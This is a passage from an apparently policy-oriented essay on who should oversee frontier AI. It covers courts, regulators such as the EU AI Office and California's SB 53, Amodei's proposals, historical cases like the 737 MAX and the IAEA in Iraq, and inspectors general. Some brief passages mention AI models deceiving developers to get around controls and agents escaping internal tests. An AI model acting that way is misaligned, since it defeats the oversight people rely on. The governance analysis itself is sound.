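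The people who publicly upheld professional norms had mostly left office already. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse records that former service secretaries, 149 former judges and Leon Panetta, a former head of both the Pentagon and the CIA, filed briefs supporting Anthropic. Serving officials could hardly file against their own department, so their silence proves little, but it meant that the public heard professional objections only from people with no power to act on them.

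The case supports courts as a check on the state more than it supports state ownership of AI. Judge Lin could intervene because a separate company had been harmed, had billions of dollars at stake and could pay for lawyers. If engineers at a government laboratory had raised the same two objections, their superiors could have treated the matter as a staffing problem. The judges also reviewed how the government had treated a supplier. They didn't decide whether Claude was reliable enough to select human targets, and relying on it for that was the mistake Anthropic said it was trying to prevent.

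Judges are also most reluctant to intervene in wartime. When the Washington court refused to suspend the designation in April, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military's supply of AI during an active conflict. A government laboratory building AI for the same conflict could expect at least as much deference. It would also be under the most pressure at that time to deploy a model before testing was finished.

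## The case for independent regulators

No judge in Anthropic's lawsuits tested whether its model was fit for war. An independent regulator is meant to assess such questions. It employs engineers who can examine a model, has legal powers to inspect and stop work, and gains nothing from the model's success.

The case for independent regulators starts from the old legal principle that nobody should be a judge in their own cause, which applies even to honest people. Suppose a safety team sees an ambiguous warning sign in a model a week before its release. A manager who has promised the model to customers will be inclined to see the sign as harmless, and so will a general who has promised it to troops in the field. Moving the laboratory from a company to the state therefore doesn't solve the problem. Supporters of independent regulation would give the final decision to someone whose career doesn't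 depend on the release.

A regulator can also do two things that a careful operator can't do alone. If three companies each report a minor fault, it can notice that all three faults have the same cause. It can stop companies racing to skip safety tests by making them all run the same ones. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has made this second argument about his own industry, writing that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, because a single company that defects can endanger the public however careful the rest are (reported in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

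### The Atomic Energy Commission

From 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was legally required both to promote civilian nuclear power and to regulate its safety, the two jobs that this argument would separate. In 1970 and 1971, small-scale tests in Idaho suggested that emergency cooling water might not reach an overheating reactor core. At public hearings that began in 1972, some of the AEC's own specialists testified that they doubted its reassurances, and critics accused its managers of suppressing such doubts.

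On 11 October 1974, President Gerald Ford signed a law splitting the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). In January 1975 a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over civilian safety, and a separate agency took over research, development and the weapons plants. The AEC's regulatory staff moved to the NRC, so the new regulator began with people who already understood reactors.

The split removed a conflict of interest, but it didn't ensure that lessons from one plant reached the others. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power and they recovered in time. The NRC and the manufacturer knew of this near miss, but no effective warning reached the operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a similar sequence partly melted a core in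 March 1979. The presidential commission on the accident, led by John Kemeny, concluded that the NRC was preoccupied with licensing new plants and that some of the AEC's old philosophy of promoting nuclear power had survived.

A new regulator therefore also needs independent habits and priorities, because staff can bring the old ones with them. The split also left the government's own weapons plants outside the NRC's authority. Their operator continued to regulate itself, and the outside safety board that Congress created for the plants in 1988 can only make recommendations. Legislators found it easier to impose an independent regulator on private companies than on the state.

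### What AI regulators can do now

The European Union has the strongest powers. Its AI Act placed duties on developers of general-purpose models from August 2025, and the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, gained the power to enforce them a year later. California and New York have narrower laws, whose main terms are:

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
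| **In force** | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| **Main targets** | Models with "systemic risk", normally those trained with over 10²⁵ operations | Developers with models above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | As in California |
| **Main duties** | Assess and reduce serious risks, secure the model, report incidents | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report incidents | As in California |
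| **Incident deadline** | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days in the voluntary code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| **Maximum penalty** | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| **Power to stop a model** | Can order restriction, withdrawal or recall | None | None |

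The AI Office can demand documents and run its own evaluations of a model. It has already sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The two American laws mostly rely on disclosure. In California, companies send incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, and only the attorney general can sue for penalties. The maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and a smaller share for larger companies.

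A regulator would learn of near misses through incident reports, but California's definition of an incident excludes many of them. A loss of control over a model counts only if it kills or injures someone. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The European Commission takes a broader view that includes serious cybersecurity breaches. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds that interpretation compelling but notes that it comes from guidelines and a code of practice, which do not bind companies or courts.

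The largest uncertainty in Europe is how far the AI Act covers research. The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Constantin reports that some lawyers think this puts companies' internal tests outside the AI Office's authority, even when an agent escapes from one and damages an outside organisation. The exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, but the Act defines those as trials of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and an accidental escape doesn't fit that definition well. The Commission's best reply is that developers must manage the risks of their most powerful models throughout development, and that many of the models involved in such tests later go on sale. No court has settled the question. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office has little authority during the period when a developer knows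 least about a new model.

California's law covers some of that period, since the largest developers must send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. But the state can't order them to stop using the models this way.

None of these overseers is as independent as the argument requires. The AI Office must also promote European AI, a double role similar to the AEC's old one. The main American testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department, whose mission is to help American business. The AI Act also exempts military and national security uses, so its regulator, like the NRC, has no authority over the state's most dangerous projects.

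### Amodei's November 2026 proposals

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive outlined a federal law that would go much further than California's. It has five elements:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they begin training a frontier model or start using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release, an internal deployment or a training run.
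3. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees.
4. A "speed limit" would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human involvement.
5. The law would moderate the pace at which capabilities advance across the industry.

The second element would give an American regulator power over internal models, where the European exemption causes problems. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for such decisions, so that officials can't make them secretly or arbitrarily. His company's experience with the Pentagon probably explains some of that concern. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that auditors would also stage mock cyberattacks to see whether thieves could steal a model.

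For the speed limit, he suggests a waiting period before a much more capable model may help to build its successors. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) gives its length as 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a wait of only 14 days. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called that delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The gap between 14 and 60 days is some evidence for his main claim. A company acting alone will accept a short delay, but it wants the law to impose the longer one on its rivals too.

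The plan leaves open whether officials or licensed private organisations would do the testing. Aviation shows why this matters.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies that American aircraft are safe, but it has long delegated much of the checking to manufacturers. About 1,500 Boeing employees did this work on the FAA's behalf, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them. The employees had the necessary knowledge, but Boeing paid and promoted them.

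Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single sensor. During development Boeing made the software much more powerful, and several FAA specialists who needed to know didn't find out. On 29 October 2018 a faulty reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the plane crashed, killing 189 people. In December the FAA estimated that the MAX fleet might suffer another 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the fault. The agency had warned pilots and was waiting for a software update from Boeing, so it let the aircraft keep flying. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in a similar way, killing 157.

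China grounded the MAX the next day, the European Union a day later and the United States on 13 March. The authorities that acted first had less detailed knowledge of the aircraft than the American regulator and less at stake in Boeing's success.

A House of Representatives committee's investigation, published in September 2020, cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of the responding employees who did FAA work said they had perceived undue pressure. The committee also found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour. The FAA was legally separate from Boeing but depended on it for facts and often for judgement. A law passed in December 2020 gave the FAA a say in which employees Boeing could appoint to do FAA work and banned interference with that work.

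The FAA had a practical reason to delegate. Its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators in March 2019 that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion. Frontier AI involves far fewer products and companies than aviation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on one American proposal, suggests that with only about five frontier laboratories, assessment by government could be faster and more independent than assessment by a new private industry. But governments would find it hard to hire enough people who understand the models, because the companies can pay them far more.

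Amodei's embedded evaluators would have the access that Boeing's delegates had. They could also face the same pressure, depending on who pays them, who can dismiss them, and whether they report to the government or the developer.

### Stigler and the charge of regulatory capture

The most influential objection to regulators comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A rule that brings ten companies $100 million each may cost each of 100 million consumers only $10, so the companies lobby for it and the consumers stay quiet. The companies can also supply the votes and money that politicians need.

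Stigler thought an established industry would particularly want the state to keep out newcomers. His examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American air routes and hadn't allowed any new major airline to start since its creation in 1938.

David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's council of science advisers, made the same charge against Amodei's plan on the day it appeared. VandeHei and Allen report that he called it "regulatory capture" because large laboratories can absorb its fixed costs and makers of small custom models can't. If compliance cost $20 million a year (an invented figure), it would take 0.1% of revenue from a company with $20 billion in revenue and 20% from a company with $100 million. Sacks also objected to a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ operations, about a hundredth of the computing used for leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns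 Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

Amodei's motives are open to question. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), a response to Amodei's first essay on pacing, Dave Karpf agreed that commercial racing is dangerous but noted that Amodei's company was winning the race. Karpf wanted to stop entrusting Amodei with so much power, which is nearly the opposite of what Sacks concluded.

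One reply to Sacks is to exempt small companies. California and New York reserve their main duties for developers with over $500 million in revenue, although Lawfare notes that startups dispute that such thresholds spare them the costs. Safety advocates reply instead that small models can be dangerous too, especially ones that anyone can download and modify. A high threshold protects competition but may miss a dangerous small model, so legislators have to decide which of those mistakes, harming competition or missing such a model, would be worse. The objection to the 10²⁵ threshold is a good reason to raise it, but it doesn't count against having a regulator.

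*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would prefer to rely on product liability. Lawsuits don't impose the same fixed costs on careful small companies as regulation does, but they usually start after the harm is done.

A draft AI bill from Anthropic is better evidence of attempted capture than Amodei's essay. Politico published the draft in October 2026, when Anthropic had been circulating it in Congress. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares it with the FRONTIER Act, which two House members had introduced in July. Both bills would require outside evaluations and override state laws on frontier AI, but the FRONTIER Act has licensing standards for evaluators, whereas Anthropic's draft let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, predicted that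 self-certified evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits.

Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court to block a dangerous model. The judge would not have deferred to the department or the evaluators, and would have had to weigh the harm a block would do to the developer. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, noted that the draft didn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. In June Amodei had written that the authorities should block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

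This is a different kind of capture from the one Sacks described. The draft would have left the regulator weak while removing the stricter state laws that might have made up for it. Hashim attributes the draft's weakness partly to fear of a capricious government, which is understandable after the Pentagon dispute. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defends the draft as a translation of the company's published ideas that left out some of what the company wanted, and says the company will revise the wording on state laws.

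The November essay is much stronger. Amodei now wants evaluators to be licensed and the government to be able to block models, and he says states should mostly be free to set stricter rules than federal law. Legislators should still judge the company by the next bill it circulates, because the draft bill proposed a weak regulator even though it followed a call for strong regulation.

### Blame for harm and silence about delay

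Capture would make a regulator too lenient towards established companies. A second public choice objection is that the regulator will be too strict, because officials suffer for the harm they allow but rarely for the benefits they delay.

Drug approval is the standard example. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. Congress tightened the approval rules in 1962. In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman calculated that the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year had fallen by more than half since the change, and he found little sign that the missing drugs would have been ineffective. Critics replied that the decline had begun before the law and had also occurred in other countries.

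Pressure for faster approval grew once patients could see the treatments they were waiting for. In October 1988 AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental treatments. The agency sped up its procedures for deadly diseases, and in 1992 Congress let it charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers. Reviews became much quicker, but the fees also made the agency financially dependent on the industry. Congress later tried to correct the NRC in the same direction, passing a law in 2024 that required it to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation wouldn't unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy.

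An AI regulator would receive more complaints about delays than the FDA did in the 1960s, because developers know which of their models are awaiting approval and can afford lobbyists. Before any disaster, it will probably face more pressure to approve models than to refuse them, though a disaster could suddenly reverse that. The regulator would still have to estimate for itself how much its delays harm patients.

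Legislators can also decide what happens when a regulator misses a deadline. The proposal that the Institute for Security and Technology examined would require CAISI to evaluate each frontier model before release. CAISI couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation was late. Under that rule, an understaffed agency would let dangerous models through by default, but if developers had to wait for approval, it would delay useful ones.

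## The case for international bodies, and their record

A national regulator can delay developers in its own country, but it has no authority over laboratories abroad. If a model trained in one country helps someone release a pathogen in another, the people who fall ill had no vote on the rules for training it, and their own regulator may never have seen the model.

Governments also have reasons to be lenient towards their own developers. A large AI company pays taxes, employs voters and may supply the army, and ministers worry that strict rules will let a foreign rival take the lead. The United States, for example, was slower than China and the European Union to ground the American-made Boeing 737 MAX. Supporters of international bodies want inspectors with no home industry to protect.

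The best argument for international bodies is that their inspections could help rivals who distrust each other reach agreements. Suppose the United States and China are each considering a pause in some dangerous line of research. A country gains 50 if both pause, loses 100 if it pauses while the other cheats, and gets 0 if there is no pause (all invented figures). If it thinks its rival has a 50% chance of cheating, pausing is worth 0.5 × 50 − 0.5 × 100, or −25, so it refuses. Now suppose inspectors would catch 80% of cheating early enough for the country to resume its own work without loss. Pausing is then worth 0.5 × 50 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 100, or 15, so the country has reason to agree even though it trusts its rival no more than before.

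Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of American, Chinese and other researchers, make the same point without the numbers in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*. They think verification could let the two countries cooperate on a wider range of risks. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that outsiders could verify and audit limits on how companies develop frontier models.

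### An atomic energy agency for AI

The usual model for an international AI body is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 to promote peaceful uses of nuclear technology and to check that nobody diverts it to weapons. The Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), sets out what a similar agency for AI might do.

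Belfield's agency would set safety standards, monitor compliance and spread access to the technology. It would begin by comparing what companies had promised with what they had published. Later it would monitor data centres remotely, for example by sending a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips. A late response may mean that a chip is busy with an unreported training run, which monitors could detect without seeing the work itself. To protect trade secrets, inspectors who visited a data centre could examine only a random sample of chips, checking them for tampering.

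This would strengthen noticing, the first stage of the feedback loop, in countries whose own regulator can't or won't look. The agency could also check whether national regulators had fixed what they said they had. But the chip checks would mainly expose hidden training runs. To find out whether a declared model was dangerous, the agency would need good tests and people able to run them.

The agency would also have the double role that compromised the old US Atomic Energy Commission, because it would both promote and police frontier AI. Belfield includes promotion so that countries without frontier developers would get something in return for joining.

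A separate Secure Chips Agreement would give governments a reason to act when the agency's inspectors find problems, a reason that inspections alone can't provide. Its members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country that failed the agency's checks. These chips go out of date quickly, so a country couldn't rely on a stockpile for long. Belfield counts only one to three companies at many steps of the chip supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each type of controlled nuclear equipment.

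Belfield's other main proposal is an allied public-private project. The United States, its democratic allies and the leading companies would pay for a huge computing cluster and train frontier models on it together. His closest comparison is the F-35 fighter, an American-led programme that shared costs with allies and became notorious for overruns. The American government would probably make the decisions, but allies could object, or leave and deprive the project of things it needs, such as Dutch chip-making machines or Taiwanese chip factories. Citing Hirschman, Belfield calls these options voice and exit.

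The allied project would help mainly by getting bad news to people with the power to act on it. Partners would have to know when a training run would start and on what data, so American officials would find it harder to keep a dangerous run to themselves. Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities and puts the allied one first on five, including safety and resistance to misuse. It comes second on security and last on feasibility. These are one researcher's judgements, and the Manhattan Project is a reason to treat them with caution. Britain and Canada handed over research and scientists, and the United States then shut them out of decisions and denied them the bomb.

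China's absence is the largest gap in these plans. Belfield considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable, and he expects the agency would probably consist of American allies too. Such an agency could keep allies honest with each other, but it couldn't give the United States and China the reassurance that makes inspection most valuable. He suggests the allied project could share some test results with adversaries, and perhaps one day admit their inspectors.

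The plans also assume that frontier training will keep needing enormous data centres. If developers learn to train equally capable models on far fewer chips, or to spread the work over many small sites, chip monitoring will miss much more of this training.

### What exists in late 2026

The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and an annual forum on AI in 2025. The panel's 40 experts summarise existing research every year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* points out that four of the experts work mainly for large American technology companies, and that governments left the panel's procedures vague because they couldn't agree on detailed principles. In its preliminary report, published on 1 July 2026, the panel warned that evidence about AI may become clear too late to act on, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary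 report on AI governance* (2026). The panel has no power to order the tests that would produce the evidence sooner.

The forum, called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with participants from nearly 170 states, and will next meet in New York in May 2027. Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) describes it as a place for consultation. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), by three legal scholars, examined the delegations' statements and found very little about a forum to stop AI development from threatening peace or security. The delegations said more about getting access to the technology.

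A network of national AI institutes is closer to the technical work. Its ten members include the United States, Britain and the European Union but not China. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the network completed its first guidance on how to evaluate models. Belfield thought his agency could grow out of this network. Some members test frontier models, but the network itself has no right to demand access to them.

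The second edition of the International AI Safety Report, in which a large group of experts reviews research, came out in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, chairs the report and co-chairs the UN panel. Both groups rely heavily on published research, so neither is likely to discover something that companies have kept secret.

None of these bodies can enter a laboratory or compel a developer to do anything. The UN Security Council can bind states, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. It discussed AI on 23 September 2026, when Sam Altman of OpenAI briefed its members. *AI needs trust*, a Lowy Institute commentary on that meeting, argues that AI arms control will fail unless countries have a way to check commitments. The European Commission is the only multinational body with strong powers over frontier AI, and those powers apply only within the EU.

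### The long chain of delegation

One objection to giving an AI agency more power is that some of what voters want is lost at each step of delegation. The German economist Roland Vaubel has pressed this objection to international organizations since the 1980s, notably in *Principal-Agent Problems in International Organizations* (2006). Voters elect a legislature, which oversees a government, which sends a delegate to an international board, which appoints a director, who hires the staff. If each of these five steps preserved 90% of what voters wanted (an invented figure), only about 59% would reach the staff.

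Voters have even less reason to study an international agency than a national one, since their country is one member among many. That leaves the agency's staff freer to pursue larger budgets and more tasks. Vaubel adds that governments find such bodies useful for unpopular work because ministers can blame somebody else. A minister who privately wanted an AI model blocked could blame the agency for the decision. If the agency approved a model that later caused a disaster, the minister could say that the experts had allowed it.

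If a worldwide agency banned a useful kind of model, no country would be left to show what the model could do.

The best reply is that distance from voters can also mean distance from lobbyists. Keohane, Macedo and Moravcsik argue in *Democracy-Enhancing Multilateralism* (2009) that critics compare international bodies with an idealised picture of politics at home. Democracies already shield some decisions from special interests by giving them to courts and independent central banks, and the three scholars think international bodies can serve the same purpose. An American AI company has many allies in Congress but probably few in the Kenyan government, which would also have a say in a global agency.

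Gartzke and Naoi (2011), in *Multilateralism and Democracy*, objected that these bodies are highly political, which makes them less insulated than the reply assumes. In a rejoinder, also called *Multilateralism and Democracy*, Keohane and his co-authors said that limiting popular participation can make a system more representative if it weakens special interests. *Delegation and Agency in International Organizations* (2006), edited by Hawkins, Lake and others, suggests that effective delegation isn't inherently harder to design between countries than within one.

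Vaubel is right about voters, but their distance matters less for an inspectorate with a narrow technical job than for a body that makes broad policy. A different weakness of the reply is that distance can protect an agency only after states have created it, and lobbyists can press national governments before then. Belfield gives the example of the American pharmaceutical industry, which lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the treaty on biological weapons because it was worried about its trade secrets.

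### Iraq's secret nuclear programme

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and promised not to build nuclear weapons. In the 1980s IAEA inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear centre, and confirmed that the declared uranium was still there. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were secretly working on ways to enrich uranium for a bomb, some of them in other buildings at Tuwaitha.

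The agency learned the scale of this only after Iraq lost the Gulf War. In April 1991 the Security Council ordered Iraq to accept inspections anywhere in the country. That June, inspectors photographed lorries carrying away enrichment equipment while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. In September the inspectors found documents on bomb design, and Iraqi forces held the team in a Baghdad car park for four days.

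The IAEA failed at the first stage, noticing the secret programme, because its inspectors counted only what Iraq had declared. The agency could request a "special inspection" of an undeclared site, but it had never used this power to search for a secret programme. The later stages worked well, and inspectors dismantled the programme during the 1990s. They could do this because Iraq had been defeated, a condition that an AI treaty can't create.

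In May 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that requires fuller declarations and lets inspectors visit undeclared places and take environmental samples. The agency took six years to correct its general rules after discovering the fault, and each country still chooses whether to sign the protocol.

Some countries choose not to adopt the protocol. A planned nuclear deal between the United States and Saudi Arabia omits it (Murphy 2026, *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal 'very satisfactory' on inspections*). Inspectors could arrive with as little as two hours' notice, but only at declared sites (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*). Iraq exploited the same limit. In Iran, the agency has had no access to key sites since Israel and the United States bombed nuclear facilities in June 2025 (Hürriyet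 Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*).

An AI agency that visited only registered data centres would be as easy to fool as the IAEA was in the 1980s. Belfield's chip registry would help, because manufacturers would report where chips went and inspectors could look for any that had disappeared.

Iraq is also good evidence that distance from national politics can improve judgement. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The American and British governments insisted that Iraq was a nuclear threat, and they invaded two weeks later. In 2004 the American-led team that searched the country concluded that Iraq had not restarted the programme. The inspectors had been right, but they had no power to make the two governments accept their findings.

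### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. It bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but set up no inspectorate. A country that suspected another of cheating could consult that country or complain to the UN Security Council.

The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three official custodians. From the mid-1970s it expanded a secret weapons programme. Much of the programme was inside Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to do civilian research and employed tens of thousands of people. An anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk in 1979 made American officials suspicious, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Firm evidence came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted that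 the programme existed in 1992, 17 years after the treaty took effect.

With no inspectors, detection depended on spies and defectors. But correction would probably have failed even with better information, because the Soviet Union could veto any action by the Security Council. The United States had voiced its suspicions in 1980, but nobody could force the Soviet Union to open its laboratories.

Negotiators began work on a system of inspections in 1995. The United States rejected their draft in July 2001, arguing that it would put secrets at risk without catching cheats. The second objection was reasonable, because a small laboratory can make a biological weapon with ordinary equipment. Frontier AI is easier to inspect as long as it needs giant data centres. But once a model is trained, someone can copy it onto a few drives, which would be about as hard for an inspector to find as a vial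 of anthrax.

### Cholera in Haiti

In October 2010, cholera broke out in Haiti near a UN peacekeeping base at Mirebalais. The country had no recorded history of the disease in modern times. Soldiers had recently arrived at the base from Nepal, where cholera was circulating, and sewage from the base had polluted a tributary of Haiti's longest river. The epidemic infected about 820,000 people and killed nearly 10,000.

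Outsiders noticed the mistake quickly. Journalists filmed the leaking sewage within days, and by early December the French epidemiologist Renaud Piarroux had traced the outbreak to the base. A UN-appointed panel reported in May 2011 that human waste had contaminated the river with a South Asian strain of cholera, but it blamed no person or group. In 2013 its members said the peacekeepers had most likely been the source.

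The UN had agreed with Haiti to set up a commission to hear claims like these, but never did. About 5,000 victims asked the UN for compensation in November 2011. In February 2013 it refused to consider their claims, saying this would involve reviewing political and policy matters. Victims then sued in New York. The UN has immunity under a 1946 treaty, much as governments have immunity, and an American appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case in August 2016. That December, Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon apologised and announced a plan to raise $400 million for Haiti. Member states gave only a small fraction of it.

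The UN learned of its mistake within weeks but took six years to apologise, so it failed at the third stage, having a reason to act. Haitians couldn't vote out the Secretary-General, and no court would hear their claims. Vaubel's theory fits this case well. Publicity and criticism from the UN's own human rights advisers eventually pushed it to act, although it apologised more readily than it paid.

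The UN caused the epidemic through its own operations, so the case is more relevant to a joint AI laboratory than to an inspectorate. States usually give international organisations legal immunity to stop host countries from using local courts to pressure them. The founders of a joint laboratory could keep that immunity and still agree in advance to submit injury claims to independent arbitration and set aside money to pay them.

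## Inspectors general, company boards and other internal watchdogs

Lawsuits and arbitration start after someone has been hurt. To catch mistakes earlier, many organisations have internal watchdogs, such as auditors, inspectors and independent directors. They can read files and question staff that outsiders cannot reach. But the people they investigate often have a say in whether they keep their jobs, so watchdogs are useful only if they can anger those in charge without being removed.

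Their strength depends on their access to information, their security of tenure, their freedom to publish and their power to compel others to answer or act. American inspectors general, company boards and the outside evaluators whom AI developers invite in differ on all four:

| | Inspector general | Company board | Invited evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Legal right to the agency's records, with national security exceptions | Legal right to the company's records, but managers often choose what directors see | Whatever the company agrees to |
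| **Who can remove them** | The president or the agency head | Shareholders, or whoever else appoints directors | The company, by ending the arrangement |
| **Freedom to publish** | Must post most reports within three days | Usually keeps its discussions confidential | May need the company's approval |
| **Power to compel** | Can demand documents but can't order a fix | Can dismiss the chief executive | None |

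### The Inspector General Act of 1978

In the 1970s, congressional investigators found widespread mismanagement at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, whose auditors were too weak to deal with it. Congress gave the department an inspector general in 1976 and extended the idea to 12 federal bodies in the Inspector General Act of 1978. There are now 70 such posts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026). The president fills half of them with the Senate's consent, and agency heads fill the rest.

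Under the Act, an agency head normally can't stop an inspector general's audit or investigation. Inspectors general hire their own staff, have direct access to the agency's records and can subpoena documents. The president's budget has to show how much money they originally requested, so Congress can see any cut. If an inspector general reports an especially serious problem, the agency head must send the report to Congress unaltered within seven days. This rule helps bad news reach people with the power to act on it, which is the second stage of the feedback loop.

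Inspectors general can't make anybody act. Robert Storch, the Pentagon's inspector general until January 2025, said in *Trump Admin Attacks on Inspectors General with Cristin Dorgelo and Rob Storch* (McBrien, Dorgelo and colleagues, 2025) that his investigators reported misconduct and the department then decided what to do about it.

The departments most likely to run a secret AI project also have the widest exceptions to inspector general oversight. Under the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* title, the Secretary of Defense can stop the department's inspector general from starting or finishing an inquiry that needs information about intelligence, sensitive operational plans or other matters whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. The inspector general then has 30 days to tell Congress, and the secretary has another 30 to give reasons. Under the Code's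 *Additional Provisions with Respect to the Department of Energy*, the Energy Secretary, whose department owns the nuclear weapons laboratories, can withhold certain nuclear and intelligence material from its inspector general. In *Statutory Authorities to Prohibit Inspector General Activities* (2009), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that six agency heads and the director of the CIA could halt an inquiry.

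These exceptions have a reasonable purpose, since an audit could expose a spy or a war plan. A secretary who uses one can't hide that from Congress, but the secretary alone judges whether national security requires it. A frontier model built for intelligence work would probably qualify, so the official responsible for the model could lawfully stop an inquiry into its safety, and Congress might not learn why for two months.

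### The dismissals of January 2025

On 24 January 2025, the fifth day of President Trump's second term, Storch and many other inspectors general received emails dismissing them. *Trump Administration’s Undercutting of Oversight Hurts Taxpayers and Beneficiaries* (Dorgelo, Romig and colleagues, 2025) counts 15 dismissals among the 25 Senate-confirmed inspectors general then serving. The Congressional Research Service counts 18, and news reports usually say 17.

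The law, which Congress had strengthened in 2022, required the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each dismissal. Trump didn't follow it. He told reporters that some people thought some of the inspectors general were unfair or not doing their jobs, and he called the dismissals "a very standard thing to do". No president had removed inspectors general at the start of a term since Ronald Reagan in 1981, and Reagan reappointed five of them after protests from both parties.

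Poor performance also doesn't explain Trump's choices well. He kept the inspector general for Homeland Security, even though a panel of fellow inspectors general had found in 2024 that this official had abused his authority. Two weeks after the first dismissals, he removed the inspector general of the foreign aid agency USAID, whose office had warned a day earlier that the administration's cuts had left oversight of humanitarian aid largely unable to function. Dorgelo served in the Biden administration, but her politics don't affect the dates.

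Eight of the dismissed officials sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that Trump had obviously broken the law, but she refused to reinstate them, according to Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides*. She reasoned that the president could notify Congress and dismiss them again 30 days later. The law therefore delays an inspector general's dismissal by about a month and offers very little protection unless Congress objects in that time.

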